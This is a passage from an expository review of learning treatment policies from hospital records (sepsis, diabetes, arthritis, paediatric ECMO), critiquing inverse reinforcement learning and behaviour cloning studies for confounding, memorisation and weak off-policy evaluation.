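The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is weak evidence that MIMIC-IV lacks much of what doctors knew, because the program reached 90.2% when given only the time. It can do this by reproducing each patient's treatment schedule, for example with a bonus for vasopressors around hour 10 and another for no treatment around hour 40. The final match was about 90% whatever the inputs, and was slightly lower with all the recorded features than without them.

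The program could easily memorise the decisions, because 30 points and four treatments give each stay 120 coefficients, while the average stay has about 59 recorded decisions. The penalty pushes many coefficients towards zero, but Benac and colleagues do not report how many remain nonzero. They note that their 90% exceeds earlier methods' 50 to 60% on this task. The comparison is unfair if the earlier methods had to predict a patient's treatments without first fitting coefficients to those treatments.

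Before any per-stay changes, the match rises from 54.8% with time alone to 63.2% with all features, so the measurements explain some of what doctors did. The drop in the size of the per-stay changes, from 13.7 to 5.6, is less informative because some of it could reflect a more compact description of the same unexplained behaviour. The program penalises a coefficient once per stay, however many decisions it affects. With blood pressure as an input, one coefficient can alter the treatment every time the pressure falls, whereas with time alone, each period of treatment may need its own coefficient.

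Some of the information that seems to be missing may be in the database. Vasopressors usually run for hours, so the previous hour's treatment is often the best clue to the current hour's, but the 14 measurements do not include it. A stay-specific bonus for vasopressors may therefore reflect only that the patient was already on one.

Two experiments would help to show whether the coefficients reflect information or memorisation. Researchers could fit the coefficients to alternate hours of a stay and predict the hours in between, although those hours would be easy to predict during a long infusion. They could also swap treatments at random between patients with similar records. If fitting the swapped data required changes just as large, the coefficients would be fitting noise. Benac and colleagues report neither experiment. They used one set of demonstrations per experiment, without error bars,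 and every test with a known answer involved hidden information. It is therefore unclear how large the changes would be if the records were complete and doctors sometimes chose at random.

### Missing information, habit or mistake

Suppose two doctors treat identical patients, and one always starts with fluids and the other with a vasopressor. The shared reward cannot explain the difference, so the program gives one doctor's patients a bonus for fluids and the other's a bonus for vasopressors. It would have done the same if the patients had differed in some unrecorded way. A few coefficients can also explain a mistake that a doctor repeats throughout a stay.

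Benac and colleagues treat all of this as missing information because they assume that the doctors were close to optimal. They acknowledge that someone who trusted the database more than the doctors would prefer the other explanation. Their assumption is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot supply. The result is best read as this model's estimate of the least that the record omits if the doctors were nearly optimal. Because the result depends on that assumption, it cannot also be evidence that the doctors were nearly optimal.

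Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who share a senior author with Benac and colleagues, drew the opposite lesson from similar data. They found 19 groups of patients with a mean blood pressure below 65 who had similar records but received different treatments. They saw these differences in treatment as a chance to improve care and used reinforcement learning to recommend one treatment for each group. The estimated score rose from −0.67 for current practice to −0.30 for a policy trained with a reward for survival. That estimate is reliable only if the patients within each group were alike. The researchers acknowledge that some groups may have unmeasured confounders, which would bias the estimate through confounding by indication.

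In one of their cases, a patient's blood pressure fell, probably because doctors had sedated the patient to insert a breathing tube. The doctor gave only a vasopressor, whereas the algorithm recommended a different treatment. The 123 variables describing each patient did not include sedation. But the researchers thought fluids might also have helped, because lactate was high, so a case can involve both missing information and a questionable decision.

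The researchers also read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the algorithm's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments. To learn those reasons, someone would probably have to ask the doctors when they made the decisions.

### When a copy still works

A hidden cause does not always make copying unsafe. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a copy is certain to achieve the expert's results. Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Two diagrams for a patient with low blood pressure differ by a single arrow:

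- **Copying works:** doctor's habit (unrecorded) → treatment → survival.
- **Copying fails:** bleeding (unrecorded) → treatment → survival, and also bleeding → survival.

In both diagrams, the recorded measurements also affect treatment and survival. The test is to delete every arrow that leads out of the treatment, then look for remaining connections between treatment and survival. If some set of recorded variables known before the treatment blocks them all, a policy that copies the doctors' treatment probabilities given those variables will achieve the doctors' results. If no such set exists, the policy is not guaranteed to match those results. In the first diagram, the only remaining connection runs through the recorded measurements, so basing the policy on them blocks it. In the second, treatment and survival are still connected through bleeding, which is not recorded and so cannot be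 an input to the policy.

An invented example illustrates why the records cannot show which diagram is right. Two hospitals treat patients with identical measurements, giving half of them fluids and half a vasopressor. In the first hospital, the choice depends on which doctor is on duty, and 80% of patients survive on either treatment. In the second, half the patients are bleeding. Bleeding patients have an 80% chance of survival with fluids and 40% with a vasopressor, and for the others the figures are reversed. The doctors can see who is bleeding and always choose the better treatment, so 80% of patients survive on either treatment there too.

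| | Habit decides | Bleeding decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share given fluids | 50% | 50% |
| Survival among patients given fluids | 80% | 80% |
| Survival among patients given a vasopressor | 80% | 80% |
| Survival under a cloned policy | 80% | 60% |

A database could contain only the first three rows, which are the same for both hospitals. The clone picks at random in each, which is harmless in the first but kills a fifth of all patients in the second. Benac and colleagues' method uses only states and treatments, so it would also report the same amount of missing information for both. The size of that value therefore does not show whether copying is safe.

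Sometimes the recorded variables can stand in for the hidden one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the theory to sequences of decisions. It gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, which a camera does not record. If the horns depend only on the positions of the surrounding cars, and the video shows all those cars, a learner can infer from it when a horn would sound. Similarly, if a bedside alarm depends only on blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen, a policy that has all three as inputs doesn't need the alarm as well. If the database omits oxygen, the alarm can carry information that the policy lacks.

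Adding recorded variables can also make a clone worse. Suppose some doctors both prefer vasopressors and ask for frequent measurements, while nurses measure more often when a patient looks unwell. A clone that uses measurement frequency will give more vasopressors to patients who look unwell, even though the doctors' choices didn't depend on how patients looked. In Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's driving simulation, which had this structure, the distributions of the clone's and the expert's results differed by 0.002 when the clone ignored the misleading variable and by 0.294 when it used every available variable. The same problem could plausibly arise with hospital data, since Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's features included indicators of whether a new measurement had just arrived.

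Even when the test fails, imitation may be possible if the treatment and the hidden cause affect the outcome only through an intermediate result that the database records. The learned policy would then need to produce the same distribution of that result as the doctors' treatment did. Blood pressure an hour after treatment is unlikely to qualify, because bleeding and vasopressors can both harm a patient in ways that blood pressure does not reflect.

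All of this requires a correct diagram, which somebody has to draw from medical knowledge. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-stage example to illustrate that an exact clone achieves the doctors' results over a whole course of treatment when the diagram has no hidden causes and the state contains everything the doctors used. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add a second kind of hidden cause, which neither the expert nor the learner observes. A faulty infusion pump that changes both the dose and the patient's blood pressure would be an example. Shao and colleagues use the earlier history of each sequence to correct for such causes, and have tested this on simulated control tasks.

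Copying errors can still build up even when the imitator uses the right variables. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found that causal behaviour cloning achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized simulated maze, 71% in a large one and 31% in a task of more than a thousand steps. Their new algorithms averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. But like DAgger, they learn partly from the results of their own actions, so they cannot be trained on hospital records alone.

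## Sepsis and diabetes: learning from decisions that were not all good

A program that copied a hospital's doctors perfectly would get the same results they do, including the harm from their mistakes. To do better, it has to tell the good decisions in the records from the bad ones, and the obvious evidence is what happened to the patient next. Most of this research is about sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors set a target for mean blood pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, give intravenous fluids until they stop helping, and start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and specialists still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

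### The AI Clinician's stated reward

The best-known attempt to improve on these decisions is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its designers wrote the reward themselves, so it is not IRL, although some reviews describe it that way. The reward ranged from −100 to +100 and was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The program used the doctors' decisions only to estimate what each treatment does, so those decisions did not need to be good.

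The researchers trained it on MIMIC records, with 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose for each four-hour block. They built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated score had the highest lower confidence limit. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, they estimated its score at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients there received vasopressors 17% of the time, and its policy would have raised this to 30%.

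Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version of the AI Clinician using data from 5,366 patients. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, as it had with one of Gottesman and colleagues' estimators. The AI Clinician's designers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that importance weighting evaluates such a policy using only the healthiest patients. They added that their own policy could not benefit in the same way, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. Their reply explains the no-drug result, but it doesn't show that the patients used to evaluate the AI policy were typical.

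The designers restricted the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. As with the Tokyo diabetes model, this reduces the risk that a rare treatment will look good by chance. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, which leaves nearly a third of the states where 5% or fewer had.

Jeter and colleagues also wanted the system to respond to changes in blood pressure within each four-hour block and to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure in a safe range. The designers conceded that four hours was coarse but defended basing the reward on survival. They cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation worsened survival, and noted that senior doctors warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good". They added that the system was nowhere near ready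 for use on patients. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a recent review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

### Weights for a sepsis reward

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used a stated reward but suggested that IRL might find a more suitable one, since the records combine the decisions of many physicians. Yu, Ren and Liu tried this in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (2019). They used a small decision tree to select the measurements that best predicted death, then used Bayesian IRL to fit a weight to each from treatment sequences they presumed to be optimal. The selected measurements were PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, and PT, the clotting time that Lim and Lee used in their heparin study.

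Doctors are not necessarily trying to change every measurement that predicts death. PT, for example, lengthens when the liver fails, and neither fluids nor vasopressors treat liver failure. So PT is in the reward because the tree's analysis linked it to mortality, and IRL sets only its weight.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes the method in full and applies it to 14,012 MIMIC patients with hourly decisions. Each reward term is a weight multiplied by the change in one measurement, with a function limiting extreme values. The program alternates between updating the weights and training a neural network to estimate long-run values under those weights. Yu and Huang compared seven combinations of three pairs of terms. SOFA is a score for organ failure, with higher values for sicker patients, and qSOFA is a quick version.

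| Terms in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and qSOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| PaO2 and PT | 14.7% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, PaO2 and PT | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, PaO2 and PT | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' own decisions | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang use IRL to produce several candidate rewards, then recommend the combination of terms with the lowest estimated mortality. The IRL criterion would instead select the reward that best explains the doctors' decisions. The reward with all six terms should explain them at least as well as any other, because the fit can set unnecessary weights to zero.

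The mortality figures are indirect estimates. The researchers estimated the long-run value of each recorded decision and plotted it against the share of patients who died. They then estimated the learned policy's average value and read the corresponding mortality off the curve. But the high-value decisions were mostly made for patients who were less ill and therefore less likely to die, so the curve doesn't show that a treatment with a higher estimated value will lower a patient's risk of death by the corresponding amount.

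The reward formula gives a positive sign to a fall in SOFA and a rise in blood pressure, which makes sense, but also to a rise in lactate. Unless the fitted weight on lactate is negative, the policy earns reward when lactate rises, a sign that the patient's tissues are short of oxygen. The paper does not give the weights, so readers cannot check this.

### How Smart Imitator grades decisions

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) grade each treatment decision by what happened to the patient immediately afterwards. They object to the usual assumption that recorded treatment is close to optimal, and to an earlier method that treats every decision as good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. Patients can die after excellent care or survive poor care, and it is hard to tell from a single outcome which of many decisions affected it.

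Clinicians helped write the grading rules. For diabetes, a decision is "nonoptimal" if both HbA1c and fasting glucose are higher at the next visit. The first sepsis rule flags a decision if the SOFA score rises, lactate rises to 4 or more, and mean blood pressure ends up outside 70 to 80 mmHg. The second sepsis rule gives one point each for a higher SOFA score, a rise in lactate to above 2, and a fall in blood pressure to below 65. It flags decisions that score above the average for similar patients.

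The program uses these grades as follows:

1. Clone the flagged decisions to get a nonoptimal policy.
2. Train an "optimal" policy against two classifiers. One tries to tell its choices from the unflagged decisions, and the other tries to tell flagged decisions from everything else. The policy learns to make choices that both classifiers mistake for unflagged decisions.
3. Create a suboptimal policy by choosing at random between the other two in each state. For sepsis, each has a probability of 0.5.
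4. Apply all three policies to the recorded states of a separate group of patients. This gives three versions of each patient's treatment.
5. Train a neural network R(s, a) to give better-graded versions a higher total reward.
6. Use deep Q-learning to find the policy that maximises this reward.

If C is the total reward of a version, the main loss in step 5 for a better version j and a worse version i is

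−log σ(Cⱼ − Cᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The loss is 0.13 if the better version scores two points more and 2.13 if it scores two points less, so training pushes the totals into the right order. Like other forms of IRL, this method infers a reward from behaviour, but it relies on a ranking of three artificial policies instead of assuming that doctors usually chose well.

Ranking the graded versions can teach the network which treatments resemble unflagged decisions, but not that a low HbA1c is better than a high one. All three versions of a patient's record contain the same states and differ only in treatment. If five points were added to the reward whenever HbA1c is above 8%, every version would gain the same amount, so their differences, and the loss, would stay the same. But a policy that plans ahead would then be rewarded for keeping HbA1c above 8%. Comparing different patients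 does not help, because every patient appears at all three grades.

Perera and colleagues report that the learned sepsis reward was higher on average for patients who survived, although it was not trained on mortality. This could happen even if the network had not learned what a healthy state is. Survivors were probably less ill and had fewer flagged decisions, so their recorded treatment would be closer to the optimal policy's.

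### When sicker patients make good treatment look bad

Grading by the next result has the same weakness as grading by survival, over a shorter period. An invented example with 1,000 diabetes decisions shows how it can go wrong. In half of them, the patient's pancreas is failing, and her blood sugar has an 80% chance of rising by the next visit on tablets and a 50% chance on insulin. In the other half, the patient is stable, and the chance of a rise is 20% on tablets and 10% on insulin. Insulin is better for blood sugar in both groups. Doctors usually recognise when the pancreas is failing, and they give insulin to 90% of those patients and 10% of the stable ones.

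| | Insulin | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Failing patients: flagged decisions | 225 of 450 (50%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Stable patients: flagged decisions | 5 of 50 (10%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| All patients: flagged decisions | 230 of 500 (46%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

If the record does not show which patients have a failing pancreas, the program can use only the last row. Insulin makes up 64% of the flagged decisions and 42% of the unflagged ones, so the learned reward will favour tablets. If everyone received tablets, blood sugar would rise in 50% of cases, compared with 36% under the doctors' decisions and 30% if everyone received insulin.

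The labels work if the state distinguishes the two groups. Among failing patients, insulin makes up 85% of flagged decisions and 96% of unflagged ones, so the program would learn to prefer it. Smart Imitator's 21 diabetes variables include HbA1c, fasting glucose and eye damage, which partly indicate severity, but not how long the patient has had diabetes or which diabetes drugs the patient already takes. Perera and colleagues say that their design reduces bias even when the data do not fully capture confounders, but the grading rule could not correct the labels in this example.

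The second sepsis rule is meant to address the problem by comparing patients in similar condition. According to the paper, it penalises a decision only when a demonstrably better treatment exists. But the formula compares the patient's result with the average for her group and doesn't account for which treatments the others received. If two similar patients receive identical doses and only one deteriorates, the rule can flag that patient's treatment and approve the other's.

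The diabetes rule also can never flag overtreatment. A drug that causes hypoglycaemia usually lowers both glucose and HbA1c, so the decision to prescribe it counts as acceptable. If a doctor stops the drug because of hypoglycaemia and both results rise slightly, the rule flags the safer decision. The rule counts a rise of any size, so it can also flag decisions because of chance variation. If treatment had no effect and each test was equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, the rule would still flag a quarter of all decisions.

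### Smart Imitator's results

The diabetes records came from 1,601 patients at Khoo Teck Puat Hospital in Singapore between 2011 and 2018. The paper's abstract reports 7,234 trajectories. Half of the patients had seven or more recorded visits. Each action was one of 20 combinations of insulin and oral drugs. The researchers held back a quarter of the patients for testing and compared Smart Imitator with five other methods.

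| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated score | HbA1c of 7% or above at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5,452 | 3.16 | 73.6% |
| D3QN (deep Q-learning, stated reward) | 189 | 8.83 | 73.3% |
| ACIL (imitates survivors' or successful care) | 48 | 8.56 | 71.3% |
| IC-GAIL (imitates highly rated decisions) | 341 | 7.53 | 68.7% |
| POfD (imitation plus exploration) | 357 | 6.21 | 66.4% |
| NFQ (fitted Q-iteration, stated reward) | 282 | 8.63 | 66.4% |
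| Smart Imitator | 302 | 13.45 | 58.2% |

The abstract reports a 12.2% improvement relative to NFQ, the next best method, which is 8.1 percentage points in absolute terms. The difference from the doctors is 15.4 points. The researchers did not measure any patient's HbA1c under the learned policies. They grouped recorded treatment sequences by estimated value and calculated the share of patients with high HbA1c in each group, much as Yu and Huang did for mortality. In both studies, a lower estimated rate may therefore reflect healthier patients rather than better treatment.

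The paper reports Smart Imitator's result as 58.22 ± 0.01%. The ±0.01 cannot include the uncertainty from so little usable data. The effective sample size is 302, or 5.5% of the doctors' test decisions. A simple percentage from 302 independent observations would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because visits by the same patient are not independent.

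The learned policy recommended slightly more oral drugs than the doctors did at every level of HbA1c. HbA1c was more often high when the doctors' doses differed from the policy's, which Perera and colleagues interpret as support for the policy. For oral drugs, though, the best results in patients with medium or high HbA1c came at doses slightly different from those the policy recommended. They did not measure hypoglycaemia, so a policy that lowered HbA1c more by causing more hypoglycaemia would look better in every column of the table.

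For sepsis, the researchers used MIMIC-IV records of 12,305 patients, which the abstract counts as 19,711 trajectories. They divided the stays into four-hour blocks and described each patient with 48 variables. With the second grading rule, estimated mortality was 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best of the other methods and 21.4% for the doctors. The effective sample size was 860 of 37,915 decisions. The two performance measures were not very consistent. Four of the other methods had a lower estimated score than the doctors, which should mean worse treatment, but also lower estimated mortality.

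Smart Imitator and the AI Clinician both recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and Smart Imitator's designers cite trials that support this. Yu and Huang's policy recommended 35% less vasopressor and 40% less fluid, and they explained that it gives drugs only when necessary. All three programs learned from patients at the same Boston hospital. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that a sepsis policy can change significantly with the choice of input variables, time step, reward or random seed. A plausible medical explanation for one policy's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

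### Inferring limits on treatment

A program could also learn from imperfect decisions by looking for what doctors avoid. Good doctors may disagree about the best dose of a vasopressor while agreeing that some doses are dangerous. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, infer such limits from MIMIC sepsis records. They do not infer the goal. Their reward is a stated one that penalises a high or rising SOFA score, and the learned policy must

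maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ κ,

where the cost function comes from the doctors' behaviour and κ is the most that the policy may accumulate.

To learn which treatments should have a high cost, a program needs examples of unsafe treatment as well as normal treatment. Fang and colleagues generate the unsafe examples with a model trained on the records to predict both the doctors' next treatment and the patient's response. They use this model to produce treatment sequences with an unusually high total reward, assuming that a program can beat the doctors' score only by breaking rules the doctors follow. A second network then learns to assign high costs to the generated sequences and low costs to the real ones. The cost depends on the patient's whole history, so a dose can have a high cost for one patient and be acceptable for another.

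The theory assumes that doctors are already optimal, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the model found a better treatment, the method would label it unsafe because doctors had not used it. The cost also rose with SOFA and lactate, so it may partly measure how ill a patient is. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of decisions because patients with higher costs died more often, but severe illness would produce the same pattern.

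The method removed the extreme doses that motivated it. Doctors gave more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute in 2.3% of decisions. A standard reinforcement learning policy recommended such doses in 7.4% of decisions, and the policy with the inferred limits never did. However, its highest recommended dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that the paper gives as typical. A patient in severe shock may need much more, so the policy could avoid overdoses by undertreating the sickest patients.

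The main measure of success would not detect this. The researchers took equal numbers of survivors and patients who had died, and ranked them by how closely the doctor's dose matched the policy's. The score was the share of survivors in the closer half, which would be about 50% for a policy unrelated to survival. The policy with inferred limits scored 65.2% for vasopressors. But healthier patients need less vasopressor, so a policy that never gives any will match mostly survivors. One of the comparison policies, trained with a handwritten limit, recommended almost no vasopressor to anyone and still scored 59.9%. For both drugs together, the same learning algorithm scored 58.9% without limits and 60.0% with the inferred ones, so the limits contributed little to the 8.9-point advantage over the standard policy.

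Other evaluations are contradictory. One weighted estimator ranked the policy first among ten, and another ranked it last. The paper also reports that the policy's vasopressor doses typically differed from the doctors' by 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving none. A policy whose doses never exceed 0.11 cannot have an error above 0.43 on the same patients and scale, so at least one of these figures must refer to different data or units.

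Writing the limits down may be safer than inferring them. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and used them to assess the AI Clinician. Doctors can dispute a written hazard, and developers can count how often a policy causes it. But such a list will miss dangers that nobody thought to include, which is why limits are inferred at all.

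### Outdated and unequal care

Some bad decisions are hard to detect by comparing patients because nearly all doctors made them at the time. The traditional sepsis protocol, for example, set one blood pressure target for everyone and usually required at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram before vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that a single target is increasingly considered inappropriate. A model trained on records from when doctors followed the protocol would learn to give fluids first, and IRL would infer that doctors valued reaching the target. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a recent review, warns that changes in practice can make such systems less accurate over time.

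Grading decisions does not necessarily help, because the grading rules can contain the old standard. Smart Imitator's sepsis rules apply the same blood pressure thresholds to every patient. Its diabetes model is also outdated, because its drug list omits SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, two newer classes that guidelines now recommend for many patients with heart or kidney disease. An inferred reward can in principle still apply when a new drug arrives, but Smart Imitator's reward only covers combinations of patient state and listed treatment, so it cannot score a drug that is not on the list.

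Records can also contain unequal treatment. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,306 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV and found that women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar for most of the stay. The paper did not adjust this comparison for severity of illness, so the difference does not prove unfair treatment. It also cites an earlier study which found that severely ill women were less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation.

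If women receive too little vasopressor, a clone will reproduce the lower doses, and IRL may infer that vasopressors benefit women less. Removing sex from the inputs would not reliably prevent this, because height, weight and haemoglobin also differ between men and women. Grading decisions by their results could expose the problem if undertreated women deteriorated more often than men in a similar condition. But if the women are also sicker in ways the database does not record, the program cannot separate the effects of their treatment from those of their illness.

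Jeong and colleagues propose using imitation to look for such differences. They would train a clone on one group, such as men, and apply it to women's records. If it consistently recommended more vasopressor than the women received, researchers could investigate those decisions. The same comparison could show how practice changed after a new sepsis guideline. So far, they have reported how well their clones predict doctors' decisions, but not the comparisons between groups. Any difference they find could have a medical reason that isn't in the database.

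## Arthritis, paediatric life support and intensive care insulin: copying without a reward

Smart Imitator's grades can make a good treatment look bad when doctors give it mainly to sicker patients. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem in training because it does not use patient outcomes. Three recent projects apply it to rheumatoid arthritis, children on life support and insulin in intensive care. Cloning still depends on knowing what clinicians did and when, which is often unclear from hospital databases.

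### A readable model of arthritis prescribing

Rheumatoid arthritis inflames the joints and can deform them. Doctors usually start with a conventional drug such as methotrexate and add a newer one if the disease stays active, most often a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, studied 1,565 patients in a US registry from the visit when they started their first newer drug. Half of the patients had four or more recorded decisions, usually months apart. The eight possible actions were giving no drug or giving particular classes of drugs, alone or in combination.

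The researchers cloned the doctors' choices with decision trees. A tree asks a series of questions about the patient, such as whether disease activity is above a certain level, and sorts similar patients into groups. The share of each treatment within a group gives its probability. A single tree spent many of its questions on the previous treatment, because patients tend to stay on a drug that works, and it repeated the same later questions in several branches. The researchers therefore used one tree for the first visit, another for the probability of a switch at later visits, and a third for the new treatment if there is a switch. At later visits,

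P(current treatment) = 1 − P(switch), and

P(new treatment k) = P(switch) × (share of switches that go to k).

The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random case where doctors took an action above a random case where they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The three trees scored 0.949, against 0.920 for a single tree and 0.918 for a neural network that saw each patient's full history. The researchers also studied sepsis in 11,482 MIMIC patients. Splitting the decision did not help there, because doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors continually, and the neural network did slightly better than the trees.

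A doctor can read the trees and check them against experience. For one large group of arthritis patients, the probability of a switch was mostly below 7%. It rose with disease activity among patients taking only a conventional drug or none.

### Recommending only common choices

To turn this description into advice, Matsson and colleagues keep the k most common treatments in each state, set the probabilities of all the others to zero, and rescale the remaining ones to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of similar patients stay on their current drug, 30% switch to a TNF inhibitor with methotrexate, 20% to another biologic drug and 10% to a JAK inhibitor, a newer type of tablet. With k = 2, the policy gives the current drug a probability of 57% and the TNF combination 43%. With k = 1, it always recommends the current drug. Doctors changed the treatment of 60% of these patients, but they split their choices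 between three alternatives, so staying is still the most common single choice.

The policy recommends only common treatments, so many records match its recommendations and keep their weight in off-policy evaluation. The arthritis score is 10 minus an index of disease activity at the next visit. An index value of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The sepsis score is +100 for survival and −100 for death.

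| Policy | Arthritis: estimated score | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: estimated score | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average result among those three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
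| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated sepsis score, equivalent to 99% survival, because the estimate depends on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The policy with the three most common treatments has a much more believable score, equivalent to 87.6% survival compared with 85.8% for the clinicians. Across 50 random splits of the data, the middle half of the estimates for this policy did not overlap with the clinicians', but the middle half for the single most common treatment did.

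In arthritis, the most common treatment appears to lower disease activity by 1.8 points. A large effective sample makes this estimate more stable but doesn't remove confounding by indication. A hypothetical example with 1,000 visits shows how a policy of never switching drugs could look better than it is. At 900 visits, the patient is stable, and the activity score at the next visit will be 5 with or without a switch. At the other 100, the disease is flaring up, and the next score will be 20 if the patient stays on the drug and 12 if the patient switches. Doctors switch 60 of the patients with flares and 10 of the stable ones. If the tree puts all 1,000 visits in one group, its estimated chance of switching is 7% for every visit.

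| Policy | Average disease activity at the next visit |
|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 6.0 |
| Never switch, estimated from the 930 patients who stayed | 5.6 |
| Never switch, true result | 6.5 |

The policy is worse than the doctors but looks better, because the patients who stayed on their drugs were mostly stable. The real trees use disease activity, which should reduce this bias, but doctors also hear about symptoms that are not in the registry. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders may remain. They also found that raising the probability of switching lowered estimated disease activity for most values of k, although the estimates became more variable. Their results thus seem to favour both switching less often and switching more often than doctors do. Each could be right for different patients, but confounding could also explain the pattern.

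### The cost of leaving out rare treatments

Suppose the JAK inhibitor in the earlier example would bring 60% of those patients to low disease activity, and every other option would bring 40%. Doctors give it to a tenth of the patients, so 42% reach low activity. The policy with k = 2 never recommends it, so only 40% would. An evaluation against current practice would show only this two-point loss, although the policy falls 20 points short of the best treatment.

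Matsson and colleagues also tried choosing the treatment with the best average result among the k most common ones. With k = 4, this version could select the JAK inhibitor, but it relies on recorded results, so it is again open to confounding. It is also much harder to evaluate. With k = 3, its effective sample size in arthritis was only 17 patients. Every new drug is rare at first, so a policy based on common choices will tend to exclude it. If doctors followed that policy closely, later records would contain few patients on the drug and little evidence for adding it.

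A rare treatment can also be the right one for an unusual patient. The researchers required each group in a tree to contain at least 1% of the training decisions. Pregnancy is one of the inputs, but only 3 of the 1,041 patients whose pregnancy status was recorded were pregnant at the first visit. The trees are therefore unlikely to have a separate rule for pregnant patients, who would get the advice for a larger group. Methotrexate can cause birth defects, so this advice could be dangerous. If a policy is readable, a doctor can check whether any of its rules use pregnancy.

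### Inferring treatment from a child's blood

ECMO is a form of life support in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns the blood. Clinicians adjust the machine and the ventilator as the patient's condition changes. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) cloned these decisions from the records of 78 children in Dallas, with an average of 215 hours of data each. The state had 48 values, mostly hourly averages of 23 measurements and their changes since the previous hour.

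The records did not show when clinicians had intervened, so the researchers inferred it from changes in four variables. They labelled the action "increase" if a variable's hourly average rose by more than a threshold set by physicians, "decrease" if it fell by more than the threshold, and "same" otherwise. The thresholds were 25 mmHg for oxygen pressure in arterial blood, 5 mmHg for carbon dioxide pressure, 5% for blood oxygen saturation and 10% for the oxygen concentration in the supplied gas. In the paper's example, a rise in oxygen pressure from 50 to 100 mmHg means that a clinician has acted. *A Preliminary Approach for Learning Relational Policies* (2020), an earlier ECMO project, had similarly tried to learn when physicians act to change a patient's measurements.

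A clinician can directly change only the oxygen concentration. The other three variables describe the child's blood, which can change for many reasons.

| What happens | Oxygen pressure (mmHg) | Inferred action |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor increases the oxygen supply | 70 to 100 | Increase |
| The lungs recover and nobody changes a setting | 70 to 100 | Increase |
| The lungs get worse and nobody changes a setting | 100 to 70 | Decrease |
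| The lungs get worse and a doctor compensates with more oxygen | 85 to 85 | Same |

In the second row, a spontaneous recovery is recorded as treatment, so a clone could learn to recommend more oxygen for children who are recovering without it. The third row is more worrying, because the child's deterioration looks like a decision to lower her oxygen, and a clone might recommend lowering it for similar children. In the fourth row, the doctor's intervention doesn't show up in the data because it worked.

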